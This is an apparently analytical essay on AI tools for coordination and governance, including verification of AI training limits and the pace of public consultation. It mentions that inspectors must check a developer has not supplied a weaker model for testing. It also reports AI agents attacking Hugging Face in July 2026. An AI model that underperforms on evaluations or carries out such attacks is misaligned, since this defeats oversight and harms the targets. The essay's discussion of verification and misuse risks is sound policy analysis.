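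*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export enforcement to test mechanisms that a wider AI agreement could later adopt. It rates video inspections of data centres, and audits of whether exporters have checked their customers, as relatively established methods. The independent evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could test other mechanisms. Neither kind of test would show how well a method works against a rival state that controls its own buildings and staff.

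Even perfect measurement of computing power might not show that an agreement was working. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given result each year, a developer could get the same result with an eighth of the computing after three years. A fixed limit would then permit much more capable models. Developers might also spread a training run over many small sites. An agreement could limit dangerous abilities directly, but MIRI, an institute that studies risks from advanced AI, warns in its *Summary* (2026) that AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. MIRI thinks an agreement that slowed progress might give evaluators time to catch up. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the developer had not given them a weaker model to test.

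### Could cartels and autocrats use the same tools?

In the example, laboratory A pays a competitor to delay a product. Cartels make the same kind of bargain and face the same difficulties, since their members must find terms that suit everyone and each is tempted to cheat. An AI mediator could work out a cartel's prices, and a confidential auditor could reassure each member that the others were charging the agreed prices. If the auditor then deleted its records, investigators would have less evidence to find.

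Political conspirators could benefit too. An officer who proposes a coup risks being reported by the first colleague he approaches. A trusted intermediary could collect secret commitments and reveal the names only if enough officers had joined. The same tool could help citizens organise against a dictator, but Forethought notes that small groups with clear common interests often find it easier to recognise and act on them. Such groups might therefore be the first to use the tool.

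Forethought acknowledges that these tools could be used for price-fixing, crime rings and coups. It still expects some versions to do more good than harm, partly because the public could use them to coordinate against abuse. It also argues that somebody will build the tools anyway, so people who care about the risks should start early and influence the designs. This argument is weakest for confidential monitoring, because Forethought doubts that commercial incentives alone will produce it. If confidential monitoring depends on public or charitable money, funders could decline to fund it or pay only for a restricted version.

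Forethought argues more convincingly that the risk depends on the design. It thinks that open facilitation is hard to misuse, and so is widely available software that looks for weaknesses in an organisation's rules. A secret agreement between a few companies needs a mediator that hides even the deal's existence, but members of an agreement to slow AI training could publish the terms, let other developers join, and keep only the technical evidence confidential.

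Narrow tools are harder to repurpose for harmful agreements than general ones. An AI auditor that can investigate any contract would be as useful to a cement cartel as to the parties to an AI treaty, while a power meter designed for data centres would hardly help the cartel. But a narrow device can still concentrate power. A government that controlled off-switches in everyone's chips could use them against domestic critics or foreign competitors. Baker and colleagues therefore want several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also advise caution with better lie detection, which could help interrogators as well as inspectors.

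A competition authority could approve the laboratories' pause on condition that they publish its terms, admit any developer willing to accept them, and let the authority put its own questions to the auditor. These conditions would make it hard to sustain a cartel, while still letting the laboratories protect their code. But the safeguard depends on the authority being independent of the companies, and an autocrat who wanted to protect a favoured company could waive all the conditions.

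## How far a technological fix can go

A few engineers can design and test a power meter for data centres, but they cannot make the authority that reads the meter independent of the government that appoints it. Nearly every tool in the earlier cases depends on some institution in this way. Supporters and sceptics of such tools mostly accept this, but they disagree about how much a tool can achieve while the institutions stay as they are.

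### The case for building tools early

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, argues that AI is now the greatest driver of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) but could help people reduce it. Useful applications include tools for forecasting and negotiation, and tools that tackle a particular danger, for example by automating AI safety research or detecting attempts to make a pandemic virus.

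Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect companies to build most of the valuable applications eventually. A funder might therefore bring a popular application forward by only a few weeks or months, and a neglected one perhaps by years. They think even a small gain could matter if it means the protection arrives before the danger.

Suppose AI systems become able to help a laboratory hide a training run in month 24, and an auditing tool that could expose the run is due in month 26. Speeding up the tool's development by three months would make it available in month 23, a month before it was needed. If the tool were due in month 40, the same speed-up would only shorten the gap from 16 months to 13. The argument from timing is therefore strongest for tools that would otherwise arrive slightly late.

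Funders can speed up a tool's development by collecting examples for training it, or by writing a benchmark so that developers can tell whether, say, a negotiation tool is improving. They can also persuade AI companies to set aside computing power, or prepare a ministry to adopt the tool as soon as it works. Funders can do all of this without a rival's consent, which a slowdown usually requires. Forethought suggests that about 30% of people who work on existential risk should focus on such applications now, a figure based on its researchers' judgement rather than a calculation.

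### Could better judgement remove most of the risk?

The online essay *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* makes a more ambitious argument. Almost nobody wants the world to end, so if people end it anyway, it will be because they failed to act together, to steer their institutions or to understand what they were doing. A society that was good enough at all three could avoid nearly all man-made existential risk, perhaps permanently. AI could greatly improve collective reasoning and coordination, and the essay's author thinks using it for this might deserve even higher priority than technical alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

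People can make progress on the plan in small steps, and a society that decides slightly better may put more effort into improving further. The plan could also leave more time for alignment research, because a well-coordinated society could hold back systems it did not know how to control.

Readers challenged the first step, arguing that people might reason well together and still fail to discover a danger in time. The author accepted that the argument had passed over such cases and that "epistemics", which usually refers to how people form beliefs, was a stretch as a label for everything the plan would need. Another reader doubted that any level of competence would make a society permanently safe. The author agreed that a more realistic goal was a tipping point after which people could keep solving new problems as they arose. The author also acknowledged that some disagreements would remain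 even if everyone reasoned perfectly, because some people would knowingly accept a substantial risk from AI if faster research might save them or their families.

The internet is a mixed precedent for technology meant to improve coordination. One reader wrote that someone in 1980 would have expected it to help coordination more than today's language models, yet it both helped and hurt. Another remembered the early internet as surprisingly cooperative and blamed its decline on companies that redesigned their sites to hold people's attention. A decision tool could decline in the same way if its owner began to reward something other than good decisions. AI note writers on X already earn larger quotas for notes that raters like, which may not be the most accurate ones.

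The author replied that heads of AI laboratories have more reason to worry than heads of social networks did, since some of them fear human extinction. The author also thought that much of the benefit would come from informing a small number of powerful people. Focusing on so few people makes the plan easier to carry out, but it weakens the plan's claim to uplift society. If only the powerful get the best tools, everyone else may find it harder to hold them to account.

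### Weinberg's defence of the technological fix

Both arguments assume that building a device is easier than changing how millions of people behave. The physicist Alvin Weinberg made this assumption explicit. According to Johnston's *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018), Weinberg coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, while directing Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American nuclear research centre.

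In the lecture *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) named two advantages of technical projects. Only a few people have to be convinced at the start, as when President Kennedy decided almost alone to send a man to the moon. It is also fairly easy to tell whether the project worked. A hydrogen bomb either goes off or does not, whereas nobody can say as clearly when a city is renewed enough or its air is clean enough.

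His main examples were devices that require less willpower or sacrifice from their users. A woman has to remember the contraceptive pill every day but has to accept an intrauterine device only once. If Californians will not use less water, engineers can take the salt out of seawater. A safer car protects people even when the driver is drunk.

These examples suggest asking how many people must keep making good choices after any AI policy tool is built. A data centre's owner can agree once to a sealed power meter, which then records every day, though inspectors still have to guard against tampering. Polis is more like the pill, because officials have to decide each time whether to use it and then whether to act on what they learn.

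In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) called technological fixes "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they could hold for a while and then give way. He also acknowledged that they tended to replace one social problem with another. He thought the hydrogen bomb was the nearest thing to a quick fix for war because it made leaders afraid to start one, but he admitted that this peace was fragile, since an aggressor would still have an advantage and poor nations would still resent rich ones.

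He wanted to steady it with more technology, including civil defence and nuclear-powered desalination plants. But a rival might take a large shelter programme as preparation for a first strike, and the second fix would then worsen the problem left by the first. Verifying AI agreements could run into a similar difficulty, because each side might suspect the other's inspectors of looking for military secrets.

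Weinberg conceded that technology would never replace efforts to change laws and behaviour, and that even a technological fix requires a political decision to implement. He claimed only that it gives reformers more options and more time. That is a strong defence of a device that makes a one-year pause in AI training verifiable, provided that somebody uses the year to work on those changes.

### Vaccines, reading lessons and three rules

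Weinberg offered no systematic way to tell which social problems a device could help with. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules for this in the journal Nature in 2008, which Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises:

- The technology largely embodies the cause and effect that connect the problem to its solution.
- People can judge its effects by relatively clear and uncontroversial criteria.
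- Research improves a standardised technical core that already works.

Vaccination meets all of them. A vaccine deals with almost every important variable in preventing a disease, so it works reliably even where the health system is badly run. Its benefits are clear enough for doctors, schools, insurers and manufacturers to coordinate around it, despite opposition that has lasted as long as vaccines have. For more than two centuries, researchers have also had a working vaccine to improve. The first came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, before anyone had a theory of how it worked.

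Teaching children to read is at least as important as vaccinating them, and researchers have studied it heavily. But no method has dominated for long, and Sarewitz and Nelson find no compelling evidence that teaching has become more effective over a century. Each reading method is used by a particular teacher with a particular class, so its results depend on training, incentives and how the school is run. *The uneven evolution of human know how*, a set of seminar slides, adds that tight routines often worsen performance in this kind of work. Facilitating a citizens' assembly is probably more like teaching than vaccinating, which limits what an automated moderator can do.

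Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz show in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery with no body of theory behind him and no standard design to improve. Almudi and colleagues therefore use the rules to screen technologies. Experts rate a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a formula combines the ratings so that a zero on any rule makes the overall score zero.

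Multiplying the ratings is one formula that meets their conditions. A tool rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 would score about 0.16, and a tool rated 0.6 on every rule would score about 0.22. The second tool scores higher because an excellent algorithm cannot make up for a very weak link between the tool and the problem. But Volta's battery would have scored close to zero, so a funder who screened every project this way would occasionally miss something important.

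### Applying the rules to three tools

Whether a tool succeeds depends on the problem it is supposed to solve. The table shows how well opinion mapping, forecasting and verification do their narrow tasks.

| Tool and narrow task | Does it embody the cause and effect? | Is success clear? | Is there a working core? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion mapping, to find statements that opposed groups accept | Mostly, if someone has written such a statement | Partly, because agreement may be vague and the groups may be unstable | Yes, in open-source software |
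| Forecasting, to estimate the chance of events within a year | Yes | Yes, because outcomes soon allow scoring | Yes, in scoring rules and methods of pooling forecasts |
| Verification, to detect a large undeclared training run | Yes at known sites, less so at hidden ones | Yes, if testers can stage a violation | Yes for inspections and power meters, not yet for devices that protect secrets |

Forecasting suits a technological fix best, because a developer can change a forecasting system, score it on several hundred questions and learn within months whether the change helped. Vaccines have improved steadily in a similar way, and this kind of feedback may help explain why AI forecasters caught up with people so quickly.

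Verification could be tested almost as plainly as Weinberg's bomb. In some trials, one team would hide a training run in a cooperating data centre, and a second team would inspect the centre without knowing whether there was a run to find. If the inspectors caught 18 of 20 hidden runs and raised 2 false alarms in 20 honest trials, both sides of a treaty would have specific error rates to debate. The results would be weaker evidence of how well inspectors could catch a hostile state using its own buildings, but developers could use the test to improve their devices.

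Opinion mapping has working software but lacks an agreed measure of success. Researchers can check whether Polis calculates its scores correctly, but they have no equally clear way to tell whether a high-scoring statement is a real compromise or a phrase that each side reads differently. A benchmark of the kind Forethought wants might help. For example, researchers could turn each high-scoring statement into a draft law, show it to the same people and count how many still agreed.

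All three tools are less useful for making good decisions about the pace of AI. Even with an accurate forecast, someone still has to choose a policy, and a map of agreement gives ministers no reason to act on it. Verification comes closest to helping, but only if the race is a stag hunt, as Landemore and Tang describe it, in which laboratories would slow down once they trusted each other.

When a technology fails the rules, Sarewitz and Nelson advise funders to treat and describe the research as long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure. This advice is hard to reconcile with Forethought's hope of useful gains within months. The two fit together best for a tool such as a power meter, which already has a technical core and mainly needs testing and adoption. Forethought can reply that automated research may shorten this exploration. But automation speeds up laboratory work much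 more than learning from elections, treaties and public meetings, which still happen at human pace.

### When majorities contradict themselves

Even if a tool met every rule and recorded people's judgements perfectly, those judgements might still not yield a decision. Suppose three members of a safety board must decide whether a company should pause a new AI system. They agree that the company should pause it if and only if two claims are true, that the system is dangerous and that companies should pause dangerous systems.

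| Member | Is this system dangerous? | Should companies pause dangerous systems? | Should the company pause this one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent. B thinks the system is dangerous but prefers restricting who can use it, and C thinks it is safe. Yet the board as a whole accepts both reasons for a pause and rejects the pause.

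Legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges that majority views on connected questions can contradict each other. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows that this can happen in any group that has to decide such questions, and calls it the discursive dilemma. In one of its examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Different majorities think that the danger is serious, that the device would work, and that the loss of pay is bearable. But each employee rejects one of these claims, so all three oppose the purchase.

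The board could vote only on the two premises and derive the conclusion from them, in which case the company must pause. It could vote only on the conclusion, in which case the company carries on. It could also keep the vote against a pause and overrule the majority on one of the premises. List and Pettit describe the underlying conflict as between responsiveness to members' views on each question and rationality in the group's views as a whole.

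They also prove that a cleverer voting rule cannot remove the conflict. No rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts every combination of consistent individual views, gives all members equal weight and treats all propositions in the same way. In *Judgment Aggregation*, Mongin (2018) treats this result as the point at which a new theory of group judgement was fully formed, because the older theory of voting deals with preferences and cannot explain the dilemma in its usual terms.

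Large groups can have this problem too. If 60% of the public accept each premise and the two opinions are unrelated, only 36% accept both. A public consultation on the premises would then seem to support a pause, even though 64% would oppose one if asked directly.

Because Polis scores each statement separately, an official could take two popular statements from a conversation and draw a conclusion that most participants reject. Requiring each statement to pass a high threshold of agreement reduces this danger. If more than 75% of participants accept each of two premises, then more than half necessarily accept both. With five premises, the threshold has to be 90% to guarantee that more than half accept them all. But a high threshold leaves many questions unanswered, because neither a statement nor its opposite reaches it.

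The Habermas Machine largely avoids the contradiction by asking people to rank whole statements, which a model can draft to be consistent. But the winning statement may include a premise that most of the group would reject if they voted on it separately. Polis makes roughly the opposite tradeoff, staying close to people's views on each question but risking incoherence, so neither design is neutral.

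The choice of procedure also affects whether members vote honestly. If the board votes on premises, B can prevent the pause by falsely voting that the system is safe. Then only A calls it dangerous, and the first premise fails. A vote on the conclusion gives B no reason to lie, but it leaves the company without an agreed explanation of what is wrong with its system.

List (2002) proves in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that majority voting gives consistent answers if the members can be arranged in a row so that, on every question, everyone who says yes stands on one side and everyone who says no stands on the other. Suppose B now rejects both premises and the pause. The members can stand in the order A, C, B, and the majority's answers become no, yes and no, which are consistent and match those of C in the middle. Discussion may sometimes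 bring people closer to such an order, but an organiser cannot count on it.

A legislature could also divide the questions, deciding after public consultation that companies must pause dangerous systems and leaving inspectors to judge whether a given system is dangerous. This division is sensible, but it is also a decision to give premises priority over conclusions. A software company should not make that decision by default when it chooses which questions people vote on. Its platform could at least show the votes on the premises and on the conclusion side by side, and warn officials when they conflict.

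Selection software can hide political choices in the same way. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning et al., 2026) cites the Global Assembly on climate, where an algorithm excluded participants from Pacific island states on grounds of fairness. The assembly had 100 seats for nearly eight billion people, or one for almost 80 million, so a lottery with equal chances would usually leave out a small island state. If an organiser had thought the people most affected by climate change should be present, they would have reserved seats for them. Both rules are easy to program, and an engineer has no technical reason to prefer either.

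### When those with power ignore the result

Even a consistent, well-founded recommendation may not lead to action. Ohren and colleagues review research on new forms of public participation and report that many remain one-off experiments with little effect on mainstream policy. They describe a worse possibility, "tamed consultation", in which citizens lend symbolic legitimacy to a decision that officials have already made. AI can strengthen the impression of influence because people interact with a responsive tool while others make the real decision out of sight.

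Better software may be the wrong investment, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose half of a government's consultations produce a workable proposal, and the government adopts one in ten of those. It then adopts five proposals from every 100 consultations. A better tool that raised the share of workable proposals to 80% would raise the total to eight. A rule requiring the government to adopt three in ten workable proposals would raise it to fifteen, even with the old tool.

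Supporters have two good replies. First, a recommendation that the public can inspect is harder to suppress than a private submission, so a tool that produces one may make its adoption more likely. Second, some tools don't depend on the goodwill of the powerful. For example, a laboratory that wants to slow down but distrusts its rivals has a selfish reason to accept verification and use the results.

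*'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* suggests that the best version of the idea might have to give people some direct influence and power, as well as aids to reasoning. That would make the problem political again. For instance, a legislature can give an assembly the right to force a vote, but legislators must first agree to share control of their agenda, and no platform can make them do so.

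### When better tools serve bad aims

Tools that people do use may serve aims that harm others. Coordination software, for example, could assist price-fixing and coups. Forethought raises two further dangers. The first is that technology that lets a government commit to a promise could also let it commit to a threat. A state might arrange for its chip exports to a rival to stop automatically unless the rival made a concession, and the threat would work better because nobody could call it off. The second is that if several states expected this, each would have a reason to commit first.

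The other danger is a commitment that people later regret. An AI system that enforced a treaty without exception would reassure the parties, but it might also preserve a mistake in the text. In line with Collingridge's preference for decisions that people can correct, a treaty could let its members suspend automatic enforcement by a large majority. This would make the original promise slightly less certain.

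Better reasoning inside groups may not improve relations between them. One reader of the uplift essay imagined a few factions in bitter conflict, each well coordinated and mostly well informed. Almost all of them were still wrong about something crucial. In that case, better coordination would make each faction a more effective opponent. Bridging tools are meant to prevent this, but a faction can decline to join a platform it does not control.

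The essay points out that the easy way to make a society coherent is to put a dictator in charge. Preventing catastrophic misuse of technology may require stronger governments, so the essay also calls for much stronger democratic oversight. But stronger government may arrive without stronger oversight, because a security ministry has money and an obvious use for tools that analyse and predict, while a parliamentary committee may have a small staff, little money and few obvious uses for such tools. Forethought suggests working with existing oversight bodies to automate their work, which is a reasonable response because it directs some of the benefit to the weaker side.

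Existing institutions have also shown that they can use power responsibly, which a new tool has yet to do. A commenter on the essay cited the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, which pursues full employment and stable prices and mostly stays within legal and ethical limits. The commenter thought that if an AI system with the same power behaved as well, people would say its makers had solved alignment. This is a reason to prefer tools that inform an accountable institution over tools that would replace it.

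### How slow is public consultation?

California took 159 days to go from launching its consultation on AI and work to publishing the report. In that time, the technology and the dangers people associated with it changed considerably. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) and 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026) cover the main releases and announcements of September.

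| Date in 2026 | Day of the consultation | The consultation | AI releases and incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | 0 | Questionnaire opens | |
| 2 July | 56 | Questionnaire closes and discussions follow | |
| 11–13 July | 65–67 | | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 3 September | 119 | | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September | 138 | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 30 September | 146 | | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon |
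| 13 October | 159 | Report published | |

The questionnaire closed nine days before the attack began, so respondents could not take it into account in their written answers. People in the live discussions may have known about it. By the time legislators could read the report, three leading companies had also released or announced models that nobody had used when the questionnaire was open.

Newsom's expert panel was faster but still took seven to eleven weeks to publish its recommendations, depending on which day in September he convened it. It didn't have to recruit thousands of people, and its members could take the cyberattacks by AI agents into account.

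Software could have shortened the discussions, analysis and writing, which took 103 days. If better tools had halved that time, as one tool did for written responses in Cambridge, the report would have appeared around 23 August. The legislature was still in session then, and the governor had more than five weeks left to sign or veto its bills. That would still have been about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

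Ohren and colleagues argue against treating speed as the main goal. They want designers to add "meaningful frictions", interruptions that slow people down so that they question an AI system's assumptions. They tried this in 2024 in experimental workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin. Four workshops cannot show that slower deliberation leads to better policy, but their worry about speed is reasonable, because a summary that appears instantly gives people little time to notice what it has left out.

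The harm from delay depends on the question. Californians' views on who should pay when an AI agent damages a company's computers are unlikely to become outdated when the next model is released, so a legislature can spend months collecting them. Whether a particular new model is safe to release may have to be decided within days, so inspectors would have to apply rules that the public had discussed in advance.
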